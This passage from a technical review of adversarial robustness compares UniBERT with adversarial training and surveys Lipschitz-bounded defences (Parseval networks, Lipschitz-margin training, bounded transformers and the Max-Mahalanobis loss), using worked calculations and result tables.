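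The case for UniBERT is weaker on SNLI. It scored 17.7% under TextFooler and 18.7% under TextBugger, compared with 12.4% and 12.2% for MRAT+, but MRAT+ had the higher clean accuracy, at 88.7% compared with 86.6%. The base model does match here. Opdoop's *MRAT*, the method's public code repository, provides instructions for training BERT on examples from TextBugger, TextFooler and a third attack, DeepWordBug. So MRAT+ was trained on examples from both attacks and still scored 5 to 7 points lower than UniBERT, although neither model is usable against a determined attacker. The dissertation overlooked SNLI when it put UniBERT's smallest lead over any earlier defence at 15.4 points, and the paper corrected this to 5.3. On Yelp, InfoBERT was the only rival.

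### How cheap the method is

Chang and Wang present UniBERT as a computationally efficient defence. Training requires no attacks except those needed to choose ε, and the trained model classifies texts as fast as BERT because it has the same layers and the same number of stored parameters. The QR repair requires 48 factorisations after each training step, about 34 million over pretraining, but by a rough count of operations this adds only about 1% to the arithmetic of a step. The increase in running time may be larger, since graphics processors handle QR less efficiently than plain multiplication.

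Pretraining takes most of the compute. UniBERT processed 5.7 billion tokens in its 700,000 steps. A training step takes about three times as much compute as running the network, so this is equivalent to running it on about 17 billion tokens. Attacking every AG News training text once takes 43 million runs, or 2.4 billion tokens. For a developer who needs one news classifier, pretraining UniBERT therefore takes about seven times as much compute as a full round of the attacks it avoids.

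Adversarial training compares less well with UniBERT when texts are longer or there are more tasks. Yelp has 560,000 training reviews with an average of 136 words. Ranking the words in every review by deleting each in turn would mean processing about 10 billion tokens before any synonyms were tried. Adversarial training must also start again for each task and repeat the attacks as the model changes, while one pretrained UniBERT can be used for any number of classifiers.

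But developers have faster options than attacking everything with TextFooler. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) reports that training with A2T, a much faster attack, made BERT and RoBERTa more robust to other word-substitution attacks too, and could raise clean accuracy. Li, Xu and colleagues used gradients to perturb the word vectors instead of searching for substitute words. Their method, FreeLB++, allows larger perturbations than its predecessor. Under TextFooler on AG News, it beat the best previous defence by 13.6 points, and it raised clean accuracy by 0.6. Like UniBERT, it can be trained without knowing which synonyms the attacker will use. This makes it the most obvious rival to UniBERT on computation, but Chang and Wang did not include it in their comparison.

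Of these alternatives, the random word replacement of Hauser and colleagues requires the least compute. Its results on Yelp correspond to a post-attack accuracy of 68% under TextFooler, about 8 points below UniBERT's 75.9%, and UniBERT's advantage on AG News is far larger. However, all the alternatives start from an existing pretrained model, while UniBERT's constraint has to be in place from the first step of pretraining. Protecting a newer encoder in the same way therefore requires pretraining it again.

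## Parseval networks and Lipschitz-margin training: bounding every layer of an image classifier

Researchers had combined weight constraints with margins in image classifiers several years before UniBERT. Images are easier to analyse than text because an attacker can change each pixel by any small amount, and the size of the whole alteration is the length of the vector of changes. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the weight constraint to the researchers whose 2014 work named adversarial examples. They bounded the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers and found that the bounds were very large, but offered no way to lower them.

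### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at 1 or below. For a weight matrix, this constant is the largest singular value. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, so a matrix that doubles one coordinate and halves the other has singular values 2 and 0.5. In an orthogonal matrix they all equal 1. Parseval training adds a penalty for each weight matrix W that grows as W departs from orthogonality:

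R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here the double bars stand for the square root of the summed squares of the entries, and β sets the strength. Minimising the penalty completely after every training step would take too long, so Cisse and colleagues take a single step towards the minimum:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which lowers values above 1 and raises values below 1. With β = 0.0003, the value used for two of the three image collections, one update moves a singular value of 2 only to 1.9982. Once a singular value is close to 1, its distance from 1 would halve about every 1,150 updates if nothing else changed the matrix, but ordinary training steps keep moving it away. The singular values therefore end up close to 1 but not equal to it, whereas UniBERT's repair makes its attention matrices exactly orthogonal.

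As Brau and colleagues point out, the same formula with β = 0.5 is a standard algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix, known as the polar factor. Repeated application takes a singular value of 0.8 to 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. Parseval training thus moves the weights slightly towards the polar factor at every step, whereas UniBERT's QR procedure does not produce that matrix.

The method also covers the rectangular matrices that UniBERT leaves unconstrained, by keeping their rows close to length 1 and at right angles to each other. A matrix with such rows is called a Parseval tight frame, which gives the method its name. Convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across the image, need a further correction. A one-dimensional convolution of width three uses each input value three times, so Cisse and colleagues divide its output by √3.

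Many image networks add a layer's input back to its output, as BERT does. Each addition can double the distance between two inputs, so twelve in a row give a bound of 2¹² = 4,096, even if every weight matrix is orthogonal. Parseval networks replace the sum of the input x and the layer's output f(x) with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)f(x), where α is between 0 and 1 and is learned in training. If f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the average does too.

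Cisse and colleagues tested the method with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step, changing every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and lists the size of the perturbation as a share of the image vector's length.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy | After a 1% change | After a 2.2% change |
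|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Near-orthogonal weights only | 95.8% | 78.8% | 61.4% |
| Parseval (with weighted averages) | 96.3% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 95.5% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Parseval, adversarially trained | 96.1% | 86.9% | 84.5% |

The full method gained 5 points at the smaller perturbation, and 11 points on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes. Clean accuracy rose on both. It fell from 98.4% to 98.1% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, although Cisse and colleagues write that their networks beat ordinary ones on clean images in every collection. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped far more, and adding the Parseval constraints to it made almost no difference. At the larger perturbation, near-orthogonal weights without the averages did worse than unconstrained weights. UniBERT's ablation similarly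 showed no benefit from orthogonal weights alone.

The experiments do not show whether a better attack would have succeeded. The constraints also place no requirement on the logit gap, and only ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights, restrains the last layer.

### From a logit gap to a guaranteed distance

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives a formula that uses the network's Lipschitz constant and its prediction margin on an image to calculate a distance within which no perturbation of that image can change the prediction.

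Let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the logits, and suppose that an attacker alters the image by a vector of length d. The vector of logits then moves by at most L·d. If the correct logit falls by a and a rival's logit rises by b, these two movements are part of the total, so

a² + b² ≤ (L·d)².

The gap between the two logits shrinks by a + b. Since (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)², the sum is largest when a and b are equal, and it can never exceed √2·L·d. The same limit applies to every rival, and the closest one starts with the smallest gap. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

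d < logit gap / (√2 · L).

Suppose a network with L = 2 gives an image logits of 7, 4 and −1 for three classes, and the first class is correct. The gap is 3, so the guaranteed distance is 3 / (1.414 × 2) = 1.06. A perturbation of length 1 can move the logit vector by a distance of at most 2. In the worst case, it lowers the first logit by 1.41 to 5.59 and raises the second by the same amount to 5.41, so the predicted label doesn't change. At a distance of 1.06, the worst case brings both logits to 5.5.

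The calculation is fast because L is the same for every image and needs computing only once, after training. Each guarantee then takes a single run of the classifier and holds against all attacks, including those not yet invented.

### Why a large gap proves nothing without a bound

Multiplying this network's last layer by 10 changes the logits to 70, 40 and −10. The gap grows to 30 and L to 20, so the guaranteed distance is still 1.06. The predictions stay the same, but the computed probability of the correct class rises from 0.95 to within 10⁻¹³ of 1.

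The gap can be misleading in real networks. Brau and colleagues plotted it around a CIFAR-10 photograph for an ordinary 56-layer network. It was 10.2 at the photograph but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network with a known Lipschitz constant, the guaranteed distance around the same photograph was about 0.24. UniBERT's gap of about 102 cannot be converted into a guaranteed distance because its L is unknown.

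Ordinary training encourages this kind of scaling. Once a network classifies an image correctly, larger logits bring the cross-entropy loss closer to zero without moving the decision boundary. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove that if training drives this loss to zero, an unconstrained network's Lipschitz constant grows without limit. They also observed the growth in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. During 25 passes through the data, the largest singular value of its weights increased fivefold, while validation accuracy stayed at around 99%.

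### Training for the distance itself

Lipschitz-margin training makes the required gap proportional to L, which removes the incentive to scale up the logits. The developer chooses the distance c that the guarantee should cover. The method then adds √2·c·L to every wrong logit before computing the loss, so an image counts as correct only if its gap is large enough to guarantee the prediction within distance c.

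With c = 1.5 in the example above, the addition is 4.24. This raises the second logit to 8.24, above the correct logit of 7, and the cross-entropy loss is 1.5. Multiplying the last layer by 10 now gives 70 for the correct logit and 82.4 for the second, which raises the loss to 12.4. The network therefore has to increase the gap relative to L. UniBERT's multi-margin loss lacks this safeguard because its margin is fixed at 100.

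Training needs an estimate of the Lipschitz constant L at every step. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound each layer separately, then multiply the bounds of consecutive layers and add those of branches whose outputs are summed. They estimate a layer's largest singular value by power iteration, which sends a random vector through the layer and back, rescales it, and repeats. One round per training step is enough because the weights change slowly, and it takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. But power iteration approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and overstates the guarantee. For the final calculation, Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term and use 128 random starting vectors, so the chance that the result is still too small is below 10⁻¹².

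Lipschitz-margin training also includes the batch-normalisation layers in its bound, which earlier methods ignored. Such a layer divides each internal signal by its spread over the training data and multiplies it by a learned factor. If a constraint makes a weight matrix ten times smaller, the spread also falls tenfold and the division restores the signal's original size, so batch normalisation can cancel a constraint on the weights.

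This may explain the results Tsuzuku and colleagues got when they retested Parseval networks. They trained 16-layer networks on SVHN and tested them against the Carlini-Wagner attack, using 100 gradient steps to refine each perturbation.

| SVHN classifier | Clean accuracy | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
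| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The Parseval network was no more robust against this attack than a network with plain weight decay. Its earlier gains on SVHN had been only about 1 point, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Still, the new test gives no reason to expect a near-orthogonality penalty alone to protect a network. Lipschitz-margin training raised accuracy at a distance of 0.5 by 34 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points.

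The guarantees for this network were much weaker than its measured robustness. More than half of the test images had a guaranteed distance above 0.029, while accuracy fell below one half only when the attack perturbed images by a distance of more than 0.5. Multiplying bounds over 16 layers overstates how much the network amplifies a perturbation.

The bound was much tighter in a smaller network. Lipschitz-margin training raised the median guaranteed distance there from 0.012 to 1.02, which is more than the median distance of 0.97 at which an attack had fooled the ordinary network. Most of this 85-fold increase came from the bound becoming more accurate. The attack distance was about 80 times the guaranteed distance in the ordinary network, but the median ratio was only 1.72 after Lipschitz-margin training. That ratio puts the typical attack distance at roughly 1.75, so by this estimate the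 network became a little less than twice as hard to attack.

### The effective margin

A developer can also correct the gap for scale without bounding the whole network. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, divide it by the network's sensitivity at the particular image. For a correct class y and a rival j, let w_y and w_j be the gradients of their logits with respect to the pixels. The effective margin is the smallest value over all rivals of

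(logit of y − logit of j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the effective margin by 10, so the effective margin stays the same. If the network behaved like a linear function all the way to the decision boundary, the effective margin would be the exact distance to it. But the gradients change as the image changes, so the effective margin only estimates that distance, without a guarantee.

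Liu and Chan's training method adds the squared lengths of these gradients to the cross-entropy loss, which discourages the network from widening the gap by making the logits steeper. They compared it with large-margin softmax, an earlier loss that encourages wider separation but does not control scale. For the attack, they used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the change to each pixel within a limit that differs between the two datasets.

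| Training | MNIST: clean | MNIST: attacked | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.4% | 24.4% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Large-margin softmax | 98.6% | 51.1% | 82.4% | 0.8% |
| Effective-margin regularisation | 97.5% | 87.6% | 69.8% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial training | 98.7% | 92.6% | 60.3% | 32.5% |

The margin loss helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, so a loss of this kind can fail on harder tasks. Penalising the gradients helped on both, but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 points. Adversarial training gave more robustness, but lowered clean accuracy by 22 points. Liu and Chan's method needs no attacks, but it computes a separate gradient for every class at each step, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes.

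### Why bounds cost accuracy

A low Lipschitz constant does not in itself prevent a network from classifying well. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing all the logits of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 that makes the same predictions. They also assigned random labels to the CIFAR-100 training images and trained a network with this constraint to reproduce 99.96% of them, which requires an extremely complicated decision boundary. The constraint limits how steeply the logits can change but does not restrict the shape of the boundary.

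The tradeoff arises when training also requires a wide gap. If two images of different classes are 0.3 apart, no classifier can guarantee a distance of 0.2 around both, because the point halfway between them would need two labels. A classifier can guarantee that distance around only one of them, or a smaller distance around both. With a very large c, the best solution in Lipschitz-margin training is a constant function, which gives every image the same label under any attack.

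Bounding each layer separately can also restrict a network more than necessary, because the product of the bounds can exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, the absolute value |x| never changes faster than x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A network with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can compute |x| by turning x into the pair (x, −x), applying ReLU to both and adding the results. The first and last layers can each stretch distances by a factor of √2, so the product of their bounds is 2. A training method that holds the product at 1 therefore allows this network to compute only |x|/2, even though |x| itself would satisfy the guarantee. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, concluded that networks with good Lipschitz guarantees can exist but were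 limited by the methods then available for computing the constant. Later designs replace ReLU with functions that preserve lengths, for example by sorting pairs of values.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a more general argument from learning theory in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. They measure the capacity of a class of networks by how well its members can match random labels, and show that for a margin τ this capacity is at most proportional to L/τ. When capacity is low, the margin loss on the training images cannot fall far below the error rate on new ones. If a task is hard enough for that error rate to stay high, the network cannot reach a large margin on every image. Lai and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of images that already have a comfortable margin, so that training focuses on the rest. On CIFAR-100,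 replacing cross-entropy with this loss raised the median guaranteed distance from 0.258 to 0.284 and slightly improved clean accuracy.

The developer sets the trade-off through the loss. A larger required margin gives longer guaranteed distances but more errors on clean images. Dividing the logits by a larger number before softmax has a similar effect, because training then continues to increase the margin on images the network already classifies correctly. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of these networks' poor reputation to default settings. With suitable settings, a small network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

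### Certified image classifiers in 2026

Researchers compare these classifiers by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed distance of at least a chosen value. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) reported the best results so far for networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Its largest CIFAR-10 model, which also trained on artificially generated images, has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a distance of 36/255, or about 0.14, and 55.8% at three times that distance. Its clean accuracy is 92.7%, still about 3 points below the 95.6% of the ordinary network in Cisse and colleagues' 2017 comparison.

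The guaranteed distances are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255. Within a total distance of 36/255, an attacker can change one value by 36 steps, or all of them by about two thirds of a step each.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, the drawback is greater. Hu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter network twice, using a different target distance each time.

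| Target distance on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Requiring a distance seven times as long lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Larger networks improved both figures, so some of the earlier losses came from a lack of capacity. LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal by updating them within the set of orthogonal matrices, and resets each to its polar factor once per pass through the data. Its nonlinearity takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged, which avoids the waste that ReLU causes.

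A certificate's validity also depends on the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe a flaw in the reference code of an earlier method that made a model appear certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Rounding can also cause errors, because the proofs assume exact real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents counterexamples in which rounding errors invalidate certificates from a formally verified program, and introduces a method that accounts for these errors. The correction reduces certified accuracy only slightly on most of the models tested, but more on CIFAR-10, and at 16-bit precision the method can certify nothing.

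LipNeXt borrows much of its design from transformers but replaces attention with an operation that shifts parts of the image's internal representation sideways. Hu and colleagues made this change because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

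## Transformers with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A convolution applies the same weights to every image, whereas attention computes its weights for mixing tokens from the text itself. A perturbation therefore changes both the vectors that attention mixes and the proportions in which it mixes them. UniBERT's orthogonal query, key, value and output matrices are not enough to limit the change in proportions.

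### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the token vectors can have any length. The proof is easiest to follow if each token is a single number and the query, key and value weights all equal 1. Attention then turns token xᵢ into a weighted average of all N tokens:

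fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢxⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢxₖ)

If xᵢ = 0, every product xᵢxⱼ is 0 and each token gets the same weight, 1/N. A slight increase in xᵢ shifts weight towards tokens with large positive values and away from tokens with large negative ones. The further apart the tokens are, the more this shift moves the average. At xᵢ = 0, the rate of change is

dfᵢ/dxᵢ = variance of the N tokens + 1/N.

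If tokens can take any value, their variance is unbounded, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. For example, with the tokens 0, 10 and −10, changing the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 0.67. With 0, 100 and −100, the same change moves the output from 0 to 57.5.

Orthogonal weights do not prevent this. The example already uses them, since the only 1×1 orthogonal matrices are 1 and −1. The general theorem covers vectors of any dimension and all non-zero weights, including UniBERT's.

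### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention that does have a finite constant. It replaces the product of query and key with the negative squared distance between them:

Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(−‖xᵢW_Q − xⱼW_K‖² / √d),

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices and d is the number of dimensions they produce. A token that is far away now gets almost no weight, and the weight shrinks much faster than the distance grows. In both examples above, changing the first token by 0.01 moves its output by only 0.01.

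The method works only if the query and key matrices are the same. Each token is then at distance zero from itself, so it always keeps some weight on itself and distant tokens cannot dominate the average. UniBERT has separate query and key matrices, so it would need a single shared matrix as well as the new formula.

The constant is finite for any given text length but not small. The bound grows roughly as √N · log N, where N is the number of tokens. BERT runs twelve attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with 64 dimensions. With these sizes, 64 tokens and orthogonal matrices, the formula gives a bound of about 35 for one attention part, and BERT has twelve of these in a row.

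Kim and colleagues compared standard and distance-based attention in a language model that predicts the next character of English text. With eight layers and a fixed learning rate, standard attention reached a test loss of 1.017 and distance-based attention 1.024. Dividing distance-based attention by the bound on its Lipschitz constant, so that it could no longer enlarge a perturbation, raised the loss to 1.079. Most of the increase over standard attention therefore came from lowering the constant rather than from changing the formula. Adding layers recovered most of this increase, bringing the loss down to 1.029 with 16 layers. In this setting, standard attention failed to train with more than ten layers.

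### What normalised inputs change

In BERT, a layer normalisation comes before each attention part, so the vectors that reach attention have a maximum length R. The normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. R therefore depends only on the scale and shift.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived a bound for this case. For one head and a text of n tokens, the Lipschitz constant is at most

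√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

Here V is the value matrix, A is the product of the query and key matrices divided by √64 = 8, and double bars denote a matrix's largest singular value. With orthogonal weights, ‖V‖ is 1 and ‖A‖ is at most 1/8. Castin and colleagues found an average vector length of about 15.5 before BERT's first attention layer. If UniBERT's vectors are at most that long, the bound for a text of 64 tokens is about 830 per head, or about 10,000 for all twelve heads. Normalisation thus replaces an infinite constant with a finite one that is still far too large for a useful guarantee. Kim and colleagues had warned that knowing a function has a finite constant does not help if the constant may be very large.

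The bound grows with the square root of the text length because one word can influence every position. Suppose all 64 tokens of a text give their full attention to the same word. If an attacker moves that word's vector, all 64 output vectors move by the same distance, so the change in the whole output is √64 = 8 times as long as the change in the input. This happens even if the attention weights stay fixed and the value matrix is orthogonal.

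Real texts fall well short of the worst case. Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant of BERT's attention layers, which is the largest factor by which a layer stretches very small changes around a given input. On passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG News, this constant grew roughly as the fourth root of the text's length. Making a text four times as long multiplied the constant by about 1.4, compared with 2 in the worst case. To reach the worst-case growth, they had to construct artificial inputs in which one vector stands apart and the rest are identical, and such inputs need not correspond to any text.

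### One BERT block, part by part

Attention is only one of the operations in a BERT block that can enlarge a perturbation.

| Operation | Constrained in UniBERT? | Largest factor for a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the value or output matrix | Yes | 1 |
| Mixing tokens with attention weights | Only through the query and key matrices | Finite for normalised inputs, but the known bound is in the hundreds per head |
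| Adding a part's input to its output | No | 1 plus the part's own factor |
| Layer normalisation | No | About a million times the largest learned scale |
| Multiplying by the two feed-forward matrices | No | Product of their largest singular values |
| GELU | No | 1.13 |

Adding the input back is the easiest step to analyse. If an orthogonal matrix U replaces the attention part, the step turns x into x + Ux, and two inputs that differ by δ produce outputs that differ by δ + Uδ. If U leaves δ unchanged, as the identity matrix does, the difference doubles to 2δ, so twelve such steps can reach the factor of 4,096 that Parseval networks avoid by averaging. BERT has another twelve additions around its feed-forward parts. Even if each of those parts had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for all 24 additions would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

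A typical orthogonal matrix amplifies the perturbation much less. In 768 dimensions, a randomly chosen U almost always turns δ by close to a right angle, so δ + Uδ is only about √2 times as long as δ, and twelve steps give a factor of about 64. The text vector x also becomes about √2 times as long at each step, so the perturbation keeps its size relative to x, and layer normalisation scales both back down by the same factor.

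In the worst case, layer normalisation has the opposite effect. If all coordinates of a vector are nearly equal, their standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies tiny differences. For example, U might turn the text vector x into −x while leaving a perturbation unchanged. The sum x + Ux is then zero for the original text, and normalisation magnifies the small difference the perturbation makes. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. In BERT it is 10⁻¹², so normalisation can multiply a perturbation by up to a million, or more if the learned scale exceeds 1. Kim and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant of layer normalisation is finite, but their bound depends on the added constant in the same way.

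GELU, the nonlinear function between the two feed-forward matrices, lets large positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. Its maximum slope is 1.129. If the matrices had largest singular values of 2 and 3, the bound on the feed-forward part's Lipschitz constant would be 2 × 3 × 1.129 ≈ 6.8, and adding the input back would raise it to 7.8.

### What UniBERT's theorem guarantees

The theorem covers each of UniBERT's 48 orthogonal multiplications separately. It gives no bound for a whole attention part, a block, or the full path from the word vectors to the logits, so no UniBERT prediction has a guaranteed distance. Chang and Wang acknowledge that the network is only partially unitary and use experiments to argue that this is enough.

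The constraint may still make the network less sensitive to ordinary word swaps, even without a worst-case guarantee. Orthogonal query and key matrices keep ‖A‖ at or below 1/8, whereas an ordinary BERT can learn a much larger ‖A‖, which makes its attention weights react more sharply to a small change. Orthogonal value and output matrices remove one source of amplification from every layer. UniBERT's more stable internal vectors are consistent with this, although the comparison partly reflects the failure of the attacks.

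A better test would measure the local Lipschitz constant from the word vectors to the logits, for both BERT and UniBERT, and divide each model's logit gap by it. Chang and Wang do not report this measurement. Castin and colleagues' method can estimate the constant by a form of power iteration, without computing the full matrix of derivatives. The test would show whether UniBERT's gap of about 102 is large compared with the network's sensitivity. It would not prove robustness, because a local constant describes tiny changes to the input and a word swap makes a much larger one.

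### Training a transformer with capped weights

Getting a real bound requires changing the architecture and limiting every weight matrix. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this for language models, which predict the next token of a text. They made five changes:

1. They replaced the sum of a part's input and output with a weighted average, as in Parseval networks. The more layers the network has, the less weight the part's output gets.
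2. They divided the attention scores by the number of dimensions instead of its square root, which makes attention less sensitive.
3. They divided GELU by its maximum slope, 1.1289.
4. They removed layer normalisation.
5. They limited the length of the word vectors and capped the largest singular value of every other weight matrix after each training step.

Newhouse and colleagues compared several ways to cap the largest singular value of a weight matrix. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by that value, which also shrinks the smaller singular values. Their own method, the spectral soft cap, mainly affects the large ones. It first lowers each singular value s to s − αs³. It then applies s + αs³ to the new value, which raises it by slightly less than the first step lowered it.

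Suppose the cap is 1 and one training step can raise a singular value by at most 0.01. With α = 0.058, the method brings a singular value of 1.01 back down to 1, while 0.5 only falls to 0.4997. Parseval training would also push the 0.5 up towards 1. Using the soft cap requires knowing how much one step can raise a singular value, so Newhouse and colleagues trained with Muon, an optimiser that limits the largest singular value of each update. The more common optimiser AdamW has no such limit, and in their smaller experiments it also gave worse combinations of accuracy and Lipschitz bound.

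The main experiment used models with 145 million parameters, somewhat larger than BERT, and ordinary internet text. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Cap on singular values | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
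| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

A bound of 10 nearly halved the accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues matched the ordinary model only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as many training tokens. A bound that large is worthless as a guarantee, because even with a logit gap of 100 it would cover only perturbations smaller than about 10⁻²⁶². They measure a perturbation by the token that changes most, not by the length of the whole change, but this makes no practical difference for a bound this large.

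The bound is a poor guide to how the model usually behaves. It multiplies the worst cases of all layers, and no single input is likely to trigger all of them. In the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴, no internal value exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, whereas values in the ordinary model reached 148,480. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the network operates far from its worst case. A tighter calculation might therefore give a much smaller bound for the same network.

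Small bounds reduce performance less on an easier task. A three-layer model with a bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's plays with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger ordinary model, though that model may have been poorly tuned. Sorting news items into four topics is also much easier than predicting the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so a small bound might reduce a text classifier's accuracy less than it reduced the language model's, but Newhouse and colleagues did not train a text classifier.

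They tested robustness by attacking two small image classifiers without attention, not their transformers. Both classifiers had a clean accuracy of about 45% on CIFAR-10, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,619. As the perturbations grew, the classifier with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly. This supports the general idea that a lower bound improves robustness, but does not measure the effect in a transformer that reads text.

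### Other attempts, up to 2026

An earlier design, LipsFormer, replaces every part of a transformer with one that has a finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues describe attention that compares the directions of vectors instead of taking plain dot products, normalisation that only subtracts the mean, and residual connections that are weighted. But LipsFormer does not limit the weight matrices during training. In Newhouse and colleagues' comparison, it had a Lipschitz bound of 10¹³⁰ and an accuracy of 30.1%, both worse than their model with a cap of 8.

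Attempts to certify transformers on images have also produced poor results. *CertViT* (2023) reports that simply lowering a transformer's Lipschitz constant leaves clean and certified accuracy very low. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), none of several Lipschitz transformers outperformed a network without attention on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the bounds for attention were too loose to help. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces attention with a shift operation for this reason.

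In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) built transformers in which each attention and feed-forward block moves its input a small step down the gradient of a function, which keeps the Lipschitz constant under control. They proved that these transformers can approximate any function in a suitable class of Lipschitz functions, however many tokens the input has. The accuracy lost in experiments is therefore not an inevitable result of limiting the constant, but the theorem does not show how to train a network without losing accuracy.

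Two recent works apply Lipschitz bounds to transformers for text. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) combines Castin and colleagues' bound with bounds for the other parts of a transformer. The combined bound shows that the whole network has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, but not that the constant is small. *WARP* (2026) repairs a transformer's mistakes by changing the weights of an inner layer. It then uses the logit gap and the singular values of the last matrices to calculate a distance within which changes to the vector entering the repaired layer are guaranteed not to change the prediction. However, an attacker changes words, and every earlier layer can enlarge the effect before it reaches that vector, so the guarantee does not establish which word swaps are safe.

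In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those certified for convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. Newhouse and colleagues' results fit this view, because their capped models trained without layer normalisation, while the same architecture diverged without the caps.

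## The Max-Mahalanobis center loss: a separation loss tested by adaptive attacks

Since UniBERT has no bound on its Lipschitz constant, the theoretical case for its robustness depends heavily on its loss. Chang and Wang argue that the multi-margin loss moves the network's representations of the classes further apart, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation to get from one class to another. The idea that greater separation requires a larger perturbation comes from *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018), a study of image classifiers. The same group later developed a training loss from this idea, and it appeared to make image classifiers more robust until other researchers designed an attack specifically for it.

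### The theorem behind the separation argument

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far apart two class centres are relative to the spread of the points around them. For centres μ₁ and μ₂ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread in every direction, it is

Δ = √((μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)).

If the centres are 12 apart and the points have a standard deviation of 3 in every direction, Δ is 4. Multiplying all the coordinates by ten leaves Δ unchanged, so a network can't increase Δ by scaling them.

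The theorem assumes that the points of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, that all classes have the same covariance, and that the two classes are equally common. The best boundary between them is then a flat plane halfway between the centres. Measured in standard deviations, the average distance from a point to this plane is

√(2/π) · exp(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2) · (1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2)),

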